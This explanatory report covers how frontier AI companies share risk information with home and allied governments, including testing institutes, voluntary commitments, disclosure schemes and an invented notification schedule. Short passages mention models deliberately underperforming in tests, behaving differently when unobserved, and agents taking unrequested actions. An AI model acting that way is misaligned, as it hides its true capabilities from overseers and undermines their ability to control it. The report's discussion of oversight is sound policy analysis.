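# How frontier AI developers share information with allied governments, and what trust between them requires

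## Why do allied governments depend on foreign AI companies for information?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve defence or research but also cause serious harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them. Few companies work at this level, and most of them are American. Governments elsewhere have to prepare for misuse of these models, which their citizens and businesses use, but much of the information they need exists only inside the companies.

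A developer's home government is that of the country where it is based and whose law binds it first. An allied government is a foreign government that has a standing security partnership with the home government. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is the United States. Its allies include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which are its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, as well as Japan, South Korea, France and Germany.

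### The developers and what they know

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, has six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five are American companies, and the sixth, Google DeepMind, does much of its work in London but belongs to Google, which is also American. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine as American, two as South Korean, two as Emirati, and one each as Canadian, French and Chinese. None of the sixteen has its headquarters in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan or Germany.

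A developer knows a good deal about a model before it exists. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points out that a company about to start a training run (the long computation that produces a model) already has the expected start and end dates, the amount of computing power, a description of the data, and a forecast of the model's capabilities and risks. It has also decided who will test the model and for how many weeks. Governments had none of this information until recently. Belfield recalls that only a year before he wrote, states first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post.

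After training a model, the company tests it, and outsiders can struggle both to learn the results and to verify them. When the British government set up its testing institute in November 2023, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and that no government or other outsider could verify the results. Government testers have since gained some access, but a foreign ministry or cyber agency without it still sees only what the company chooses to publish, usually when the model goes on sale. Outsiders can also probe a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping an attacker, after release, but they cannot see which weaknesses the company found earlier or how it dealt with them.

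Incidents are even harder to observe from outside the company. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance for cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) take significant actions nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance as mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents. These incidents can happen before a model has any customers, and unless the agent reaches someone else's system, the company may be the only party that notices.

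Companies have reasons to withhold such information. Release dates and costs are useful to competitors, and a full description of a model's security would be useful to a thief. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly that its security is adequate, and privately tell trusted governments which of RAND's five security levels for protecting AI models it has reached.

Allied governments can learn some things without a company's help. Belfield notes that the largest data centres are becoming hard to conceal and that satellite images can show their gas turbines or power connections, so an ally can get some idea of a company's computing power. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download and run it, so any government with competent testers can test it. The US testing centre did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. An ally depends most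 on the company for information about closed models, especially those that nobody outside the company has used yet.

Companies also depend on governments to some extent. The British founding paper argues that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A company may know how its model answers a question about weapons but be unable to judge how much that answer would help someone build one.

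### The British and American institutes

Two government bodies do the most to close this gap between the companies and the British and American governments. The older is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began as the AI Safety Institute. On 2 November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the government was turning its Frontier AI Taskforce into a more permanent body. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) gave the body's mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

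The founding paper gave AISI three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and others share information. The third was included because developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with government, while competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. A trusted intermediary could help with both problems. All of this was to be voluntary. AISI is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe.

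In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now describes its mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

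Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it and adjusted its priorities, according to SSTI, a group that follows US science and technology policy. The new name was in use by June 2025. In remarks the department published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation that others had pursued "under the guise of national security". An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though earlier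 work still carries the abbreviation CAISI.

CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. A NIST bulletin announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before deployment. This work resembles AISI's, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists the task of representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That is an ordinary job for an American agency, but it means that an ally hoping to learn about American models through CAISI might use what it learns to write rules, some of which CAISI is instructed to resist.

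There are also doubts about the centre's independence and capacity. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If it does not resume publishing, allies will lose a public source and have to rely more on private channels.

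### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of what companies owe governments often conflate three activities that need different rules. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continually, before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as somebody identifies an incident |
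| Direction | Between all the parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties, with outside help in serious cases |

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks. If the company chooses to tell a ministry privately, it is sharing information through a briefing, which is a deliberate, non-public account of a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards. If an agent running on the model later enters a stranger's server and the law requires the company to tell an authority, that notice is an incident report. Incident notification covers both this report and telling the server's owner. Incident response means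 stopping the agent, finding out how it got in and helping to repair the damage.

Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum warns that its value falls quickly when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a commercial advantage. Companies would say less if every confidential conversation could trigger a formal reporting duty. The Forum therefore wants reporting duties to cover clearly defined, serious events, with near-misses and early warning signs shared voluntarily. Its members have an interest in narrow definitions because the duties would bind them. The argument still has some merit, since an authority that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But under this approach, an ally would learn of near-misses only if the company chose to share them, and these may be the most useful things for it to hear about early.

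Governments do not always define reporting in the same way. The US guidance of October 2026, which CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, treats reporting as the last of five stages in handling an incident, after preparing, detecting, responding and recovering. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying government among the recommended steps. The practices are voluntary, so a company that follows them reports incidents without the legal duty that usually accompanies reporting.

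Mandatory reporting rests on a law, an order or an agreement. An allied government whose law does not reach the company, and which has no agreement with it, has no right to reports and depends on voluntary sharing, which is still immature. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with limits on how each may use what it learns. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to extend such sharing to governments.

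### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The practice of briefing governments grew out of three voluntary texts. The first came from the White House on 21 July 2023 and listed commitments by seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the full text. In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing this information and to engage closely with governments, "including the U.S. government".

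That wording leaves room for allies, and the US government had consulted twenty foreign governments on the text, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. But the companies named no foreign government as a recipient and set no deadline for sharing information. They also promised public reports on significant new models, but would include the results of dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that publishing them was responsible. That exception is sensible, but it means the findings a security agency most wants to read are the most likely to be missing from the public reports.

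The second text came from the summit at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November 2023. Ten countries and the European Union joined the leading companies in a session on safety testing; New Zealand was the only Five Eyes member not listed. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after deployment. The UK government's press release called this a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for determining safety.

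Governments would plan to share the results with "other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed", where they could do so safely, securely and appropriately. This matters to allies because it bases a country's claim to information on the model's use there, regardless of where the developer is based. But the promise is between governments, so the developer's home country learns the results first and then judges what it can safely pass on.

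In May 2024, sixteen companies at the Seoul summit signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and be open about how they did so, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they could not publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

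The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. By that definition, the United States is home to nine companies on the original list and Canada to one, Cohere. Britain, which announced the commitments with South Korea, has none.

The clause names only home governments, but it introduces them with "including", so an allied government can also count as a trusted actor if a company chooses to trust it. The "appointed body" could be an allied institute such as AISI if the home government chose it. Another clause, on outside evaluations, refers to bodies that the companies' governments "deem appropriate", which supports this reading but does not settle it. The commitment to share confidential detail is also weaker than the one on public transparency. Companies "will" provide public transparency, but they "should" share confidential detail,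 and only "as appropriate". The text does not specify when they should share it, what a briefing must contain or whether the home government may pass the contents to an ally.

The drafters may have had good reason to stop there. The signatories included nine American companies, one Chinese company and two from the United Arab Emirates, and few governments would have wanted a text that obliged their own companies to share confidential information with all the other governments. Naming the home government gave each company one obvious recipient. It also fitted the main argument for telling governments anything before a model is finished, which, as Belfield puts it, is that states want to be sure nobody is carrying out a dangerous or secret training run in their jurisdiction. An ally usually has no such run in its jurisdiction, so its interest begins when the finished model reaches its citizens,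 its companies and the people who would attack them.

If an American model can find serious flaws in the software of British or Australian hospitals, its misuse could harm patients in those countries. The developer may have known about this ability for months. The US government can influence whether the developer may share what it knows, because US laws bind the developer. These laws include export controls, which forbid the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign persons without permission. The allied government has a strong reason to want the information early, but under the texts of 2023 and 2024 it can only ask for it.

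## What should a company tell an allied government, and when?

An allied government usually can't require a company to share information, so it has to choose its questions well. Useful questions are about information that would change what the government does, such as which systems it repairs first or when it keeps its testers available. The company has to weigh that benefit against the damage a leak would do, and each additional government it tells makes a leak more likely.

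A leak can harm security as well as cost the company money. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on what unofficial US-Chinese talks can safely cover, separates "proliferation" (spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems) from "unintended capabilities disclosure" (revealing how dangerous a developer's or a country's systems already are). A spy in an allied ministry could cause either kind of harm.

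### What each kind of information is for

Training plans are the earliest thing a company could share. Belfield would include the dates, computing power and data of a training run, along with the location, owner and power source of the computing cluster. An ally can use the dates to have testers ready when training ends. The description of the data helps the ally choose those testers, since a model trained on biological sequences needs biologists to test it. If the plans leak, competitors may rush out their own models, and a saboteur learns which cluster to attack.

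Researchers disagree about how much technical detail a government should get. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe a model's architecture and training techniques to governments, though not to each other. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving architecture, datasets and training techniques out of reports, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. The narrower rule makes more sense for an ally, because an ally's decisions depend on what the model can do and who will have it, and it can rarely act on knowing how the model works inside.

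A capability forecast is a company's estimate of how capable a model will be and whether it will approach one of the company's own risk thresholds. An ally can use it to start work that takes a long time, such as hiring specialists or replacing old software. But the forecast is weak evidence of what the model will be able to do. Belfield notes that training produces surprises, so he suggests that companies explain how they will watch for them during the run. A leaked forecast would help competitors and might prompt a hostile state to try to steal the model.

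Results from dangerous-capability tests are more useful because they describe a model that exists. In cyber security, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting abilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws, writing malware, phishing, breaking encryption and self-replication. The specific ability matters because it affects how a ministry should respond. If a model is good at exploiting flaws, the ministry can prioritise repairs to hospital systems, and if it is good at phishing, the ministry has a reason to train staff. If the results leak, attackers learn what to look for in this model and in its rivals.

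An ally also needs to know roughly how long the model's safeguards are likely to hold, because that is how long it has before attackers can use the capabilities they block. Sharing a general description of the safeguards is fairly harmless, but an unfixed way around them is probably the most dangerous item on this list once the model is on sale, since anyone who reads it can use it the same day. A company should share it only with people who will help fix it.

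Information about internal use covers which employees and automated systems are already working with an unreleased model, and what the model is allowed to do. An ally with this information knows that a capability exists, and that an accident or theft could happen before any launch. If leaked, details of access rules and monitoring would help a malicious employee evade both.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An ally that knows a company protects its weights poorly should assume that hostile states may soon have the model, regardless of the release plan. It may also want to avoid relying on the model. In 2024 the US Commerce Department argued, in a passage that Belfield quotes, that its own government would find it hard to rely on a model without knowing that it could withstand attack. An ally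 can usually manage with an overall security level rather than a full account of the defences, which would help a thief.

If a company shares its release plans, an ally's cyber agencies, police and schools know how long they have to prepare. The US government already gets a form of advance notice. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to give it a preview of its latest models (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Even a rough window of a few weeks would be useful to an ally. A leak would mostly help competitors, and the damage would end on launch day.

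### Reports around a training run

Belfield wants companies to share several of these items together because they can be checked against each other. Computing power, training time and the amount of data should roughly match the capability the company predicts. If a company reports an enormous training run but predicts only modest capability, a government has reason to ask more questions. An ally that receives only the forecast can't make this comparison and has few other ways to check the forecast.

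He makes a similar case for naming the testers in advance. If a company states before training which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks, everyone can later compare the plan with what happened. He doubts that any of this would burden companies much, since writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the training run costs. But he wrote mainly about the public and home governments, and did not work out what a company should tell an allied government.

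In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone addressed a situation closer to an ally's. They wrote in 2023, the week three leading developers promised the British government early access to their models. They proposed that developers also voluntarily send the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small British government unit, a "training run report" on each of their most powerful new models.

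The report would have two main parts. One would describe the tests the company had run, including those for dangerous abilities, with their results, who ran them and what precautions the testers took. The other would give the computing power, the training time, and the number, type and location of the chips. The company would send a version before training, during training, before release and after release, each fuller than the last. Ideally the government would have at least a month's notice before training and another month's before release.

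Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why access to the model could not replace the report. The company might have run tests that the government lacked the staff or skill to repeat. Someone using the model cannot see some facts, such as the computing power used. And a report can arrive before there is a finished model to test. The first reason is weaker than it was in 2023 because the British government now has AISI, but the other two still hold.

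Mulani and Whittlestone expected that a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. To limit leaks, only a few trusted staff would see full reports, and the companies and the government would agree on who else could see each item and how they could use it. Mulani and Whittlestone also worried that companies might avoid tests whose results could embarrass them, so they suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. Companies would have more reason to avoid such tests if several allies read the reports, because each ally has its own regulators and courts.

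### Disclosing a dangerous capability

A company reports on a training run at set stages, but it may discover something alarming between reports. O'Brien and colleagues designed a scheme for that case after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry and research. They borrowed the idea from software security, where a person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

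Under a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, whoever finds a potentially harmful AI capability, usually the developer but sometimes an outside tester, would report it to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report is and pass it to the agencies, companies and other bodies that can reduce the harm. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Each report would cover the tests and their results, the computing power used, and the measures the company had taken or planned. Companies that fail to report, or report inaccurately, would face penalties.

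The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers both know that the capability exists and can get a model that has it. The order in which people learn of the capability therefore matters, and a single careless public post could cut that time short.

O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a developer that discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cyber agency. The agency confirms the finding, the developer tightens its security, and together they use the model to find flaws so that defenders can repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect.

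In this scenario, the danger extends to infrastructure in "the US and other nations", but the good outcome covers only the United States. O'Brien and colleagues list warning other governments among the possible American responses, through the Five Eyes, direct contact with particular countries or wider non-proliferation bodies. They leave open how this would work and which differences in law would get in the way. Under their scheme, an ally would therefore hear of the capability second-hand, after the US government had decided that it should.

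### Models in use inside the company

Both proposals were developed when public release was the main event to prepare for. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers internal use, which starts earlier. Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before customers see them, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

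Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious software flaws on its own. An early version was in use inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. A government that relied on public announcements would have known nothing about it for those six weeks. Anthropic then gave the model to a small set of partners and did not plan a general release, because of what attackers could do with it.

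A rule requiring notice one month before general release would never have applied to Mythos Preview. Kolt and colleagues had already asked whether reporting should start at a fixed time or when a model crosses a capability threshold, and noted that thresholds may be harder to define. The Mythos Preview case is a good reason to use both triggers.

Delaney and colleagues propose a way to decide when to report. The company first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes its behaviour harder to trust. If so, the company asks whether the new system undermines its existing safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A company with no safety case has to write one. If the change is significant, the company should send the regulator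 a full update within 14 days. It should also report every three months even if nothing large has changed, because many small improvements can add up.

The safety case has to address harm caused by the model acting on its own and harm caused by an employee or contractor. For each, the company considers whether means, motive and opportunity exist. The evidence might include how much of the company's real programming the model can do, how it behaves when it seems able to misbehave unobserved, and what systems it can reach. Details about guarding against employees belong in a separate confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues also expect a company to present the strongest arguments against its conclusion and to explain anything it leaves out.

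A report due 14 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview would have reached a regulator by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. But the guide is written for the laws of California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, so its reports go to regulators in those places. Companies that sign the European code must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to build other models, though Delaney and colleagues find it less clear how far EU law covers internal use. EU members therefore have at least a possible legal route to this information. Britain, Australia and Japan have no comparable route under these frameworks and would have to ask the company for a copy.

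### OpenAI's briefings in April 2026

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was briefing governments on its own cyber model. On 21 April 2026 it held an event in Washington for about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the US federal government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber there, which it had begun offering to approved users the week before.

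Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company planned to release a widely available version with strong safeguards and a more permissive one for approved defenders. He said this would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, proposed working with government departments to choose the most important uses and build channels for sharing threat intelligence across sectors.

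The audience at this event was American. OpenAI's briefings for Five Eyes members were separate and meant to get the allied governments vetted and signed up to use the model. Axios reported that these briefings were only starting that week, although its article's opening sentence says OpenAI briefed the allies over the previous week. Axios did not report what OpenAI told the allies, which officials attended or whether they saw the same demonstration.

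The evidence for the Washington event is good. Axios quoted no documents but attributed specific remarks to two named executives, and a week later Baker described what was probably the same event on the record to CNN. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels of* ... (Gold, 2026) reports Baker's account of a hands-on workshop with officials from the Pentagon, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the defence research agency DARPA, but does not mention the Five Eyes.

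The evidence for the allied briefings is thinner, since Axios said only that it had learned of them and gave no source. Reuters wrote in *OpenAI briefs US agencies, Five Eyes on new cybersecurity product, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not independently verify the report and that OpenAI had not immediately responded. The briefings probably took place, because OpenAI wanted government users and later built such relationships openly. In November it described its work with NATO and allied cyber agencies in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, but that doesn't show what allies heard in April.

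If Axios has the dates right, the allies heard about the model after its first users had received it. Combining a briefing with an invitation to a trusted-access programme also gives the company a reason to dwell on what the model can do for defenders. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave US House committee staff a more formal, classified briefing on recent models and their implications for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

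### An illustrative schedule

This example and its numbers are invented. A US developer is testing an unreleased model on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completes a long attack, from first entry to control of the whole network, which no earlier model had managed. In more careful tests two weeks later, it succeeds in six of ten attempts. The developer plans to release the model some months after that.

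| Moment | Home government | Close ally's institute | Other allies | Public | Reason for the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finding | Within 72 hours: the test, the result, the doubts about it, and who can use the model | Short notice of an unconfirmed cyber result, with the date of the retest | Nothing | Nothing | The result may be a fluke. The home government can help guard the model, and the institute can book testers and suggest a better test |
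| Confirmation, two weeks later | Full results, internal-use report, security of the weights | Results and methods, then access to the model | Warning that attackers' abilities may soon rise, with advice on urgent repairs but no model named | Nothing | Most allies can act on the advice without the details. Publicity would tell attackers what to steal or copy |
| One month before release | Release plan, safeguards, known weaknesses | The same, limited to weaknesses its testers can help to fix | Likely release dates, summary of the capability, outline of safeguards | Nothing | Every ally now needs time to prepare. Unfixed weaknesses stay with those working on them |
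| Release day | Final results and late changes | The same | Updated summary and a named contact | Main result, its limits, general description of safeguards | Customers can now discover the capability themselves, so hiding it protects little. Working attack methods stay private |
| One month after release | Misuse seen, safeguards that failed, repairs | The same, with a request to retest | Misuse affecting their country, and how to detect it | Summary of misuse and of repaired weaknesses | Allies need signs of attacks on their own systems. The public can hear of a weakness once the company has fixed it |

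The deadlines come from existing rules and proposals. O'Brien and colleagues point to a US law that allows 72 hours for reporting certain cyber incidents. Delaney and colleagues set the two-week limit, and the month before release comes from Mulani and Whittlestone.

The schedule is most likely to fail for the close ally's institute. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. In October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon,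 according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If the American tests take up the whole period before release, the institute gets the model too late. So under the schedule, the company first sends it a written notice, separate from access to the model. The notice would at least let the institute plan, if the home government allows the company to send one.

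The case for giving other allies less information, as shown in their column, rests on the risk of leaks and on what each government could do with the details. The difference may look unfair, since these allies' hospitals run much the same software as British or American ones. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient should be able to protect the information, understand it, and act on it impartially. An ally that meets those conditions has a good claim to be treated like the close ally. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that a company could share information with only some bodies within a government. For example, a cyber agency could receive test results that a trade ministry does not see.

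### Early warnings and uncertain results

A company might reasonably object to sending the first notice. Two successes in ten attempts could be luck, and a simulated network may have no defenders. An ally that interrupts other work for a false alarm may ignore the next warning. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

But waiting for certainty uses up the time that defenders need. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks, and METR, an outside evaluator, had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release. Governments move much more slowly, and Axios noted that many agencies have old systems that are hard to secure and patch. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber authorities called for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that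 new AI models pose urgent cyber*, 2026). They expected the threat within months (Stanciuc, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help defenders more than attackers.

Early results can also underestimate what a model can do. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately underperform in tests, and models often perform better once testers give them better tools. A company that stays silent because its first result is uncertain is assuming that the model is less capable than the result suggests.

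The objection is strongest against telling many governments at once, or asking any of them to spend heavily based on a forecast. It is much weaker against sending a short notice to one or two bodies that can evaluate it. The institute loses a few days of planning if the result turns out to be wrong, whereas defenders lose weeks if the result is right and nobody sent the notice.

To show how far allies can rely on the result, the notice should give the number of attempts, what the simulation left out, the best argument that the result is wrong, and the date of the next test. Until the result is confirmed, an ally should take only steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as reserving testers or checking which of its systems have gone longest without repair. Larger steps, such as taking a hospital network offline for urgent work, can wait. If the retest does not confirm the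 result, the company should tell everyone who received the warning, because allies will take the next one more seriously if they have seen the company correct itself.

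## Should the company, its home government or an institute do the telling?

A warning about a dangerous model can reach an allied government by four routes. The company can contact the ally directly, or tell its home government, which can pass the warning on. A testing institute that has examined the model can tell its counterpart in the allied country. An industry body could collect information from several companies and give it to governments, though none does this yet. The table shows how each route would probably work for an unreleased American model.

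| Route | Speed | Detail | Secrecy | Accountability | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to ally | Hours or days, if the company knows whom to call | Potentially full, and the ally can ask questions | Few people see the warning, but the company has to judge who abroad can keep it | The company's managers | The company, and the home government where its law applies |
| Company to home government to ally | Slower, because officials review the warning first | Often a summary, sometimes with intelligence added | Secure government systems, but more readers | The home country's voters and legislature | The company or the home government |
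| Institute to institute | Days if testing is complete, weeks if not | Good on test results, weaker on training and internal use | Specialist staff and agreed handling rules | Ministers in each country | The company or either government |
| Industry body to ally | Unknown | Probably limited to what all members will release | Contracts between the members | The member companies | The body or any member with the information |

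Briefing allied governments directly is fast because only the company has to decide to share. Its engineers can also explain how uncertain a result is, which an official relaying a summary may not be able to do. OpenAI used this route for its Five Eyes briefings in April 2026. But the route depends on whom the company knows, so a company with staff in London and none in Wellington will probably reach the right official in Britain before the right one in New Zealand.

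Companies often tell the US government before anyone else. Anthropic briefed the US cyber agency before it announced Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, and he recommended strengthening those channels before creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Stronger channels would help an ally only if the US government passed on what it learned.

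The US government can add information a company lacks, such as classified intelligence on what hostile states are attempting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could receive sensitive reports and distribute them to American agencies equipped to act. It also accepts that the government may want to stay ambiguous about a new capability for a while, to give policymakers time to respond. An ally that relied on the US government for this information would have to wait until then, and CSET warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

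Allies also have to cope with policy changes in Washington. On 30 June 2026 the Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models, less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile.

When testing institutes share a test result, both the sender and the recipient have staff who can understand it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding agreements to give the American institute access to their models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

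This route depends on the companies' cooperation and both governments' consent. In October 2026 the White House dropped its request that companies keep new models from AISI until US testers had finished. When Bloomberg asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the new arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

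### What the institutes should share

Even when both governments consent, an institute has to decide how much to pass on. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should give to the international network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Union established in November 2024. She takes the two institutes' point of view because they have more direct access to the companies than other members do.

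Thurnherr sees three benefits for institutes that share information. Sharing can help them reach consensus, and if they agree on testing methods and safety standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the most lightly regulated country. It also builds trust, since other countries face risks from models that only the British and American institutes can examine early. Finally, it builds capacity, because both institutes have limited resources and others could take on part of the research instead of repeating it.

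The main risk is that companies stop cooperating. A developer that sees its secrets spreading abroad can tell the institute less, and an institute with no power to compel answers may not know what to ask for. The other risk is leaks. Stolen weights would help a rival state catch up, and leaked test results could show competitors which lines of research are promising. A full account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help an attacker draw it out too.

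To weigh these risks, Thurnherr sorts information that seems worth sharing into three categories. The category depends on whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

| Thurnherr's category | What it contains | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": no to both questions | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole network by default |
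| "Gray Area": the answers are unclear | Early research, risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust": a clear yes to either question | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold from the network for now, and perhaps share with particular allies |

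Before release, she holds back results and access because a leak could help commercial competitors and rival states, and would make the company trust the institute less. Detailed reports of cyber incidents could show thieves where a developer is vulnerable.

The "High Trust" category contains much of what an ally most needs before a launch. Test results move to the "Gray Area" once the model is on the market, but by then the ally has lost its time to prepare. Thurnherr partly solves this by allowing the institutes to share such information with individual allies. She also says future work should split her categories more finely. This would especially help with warnings, since a general warning that names no model is much less sensitive than a full test result.

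Since then, the network has mostly worked on the kind of material Thurnherr would share freely. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside it.

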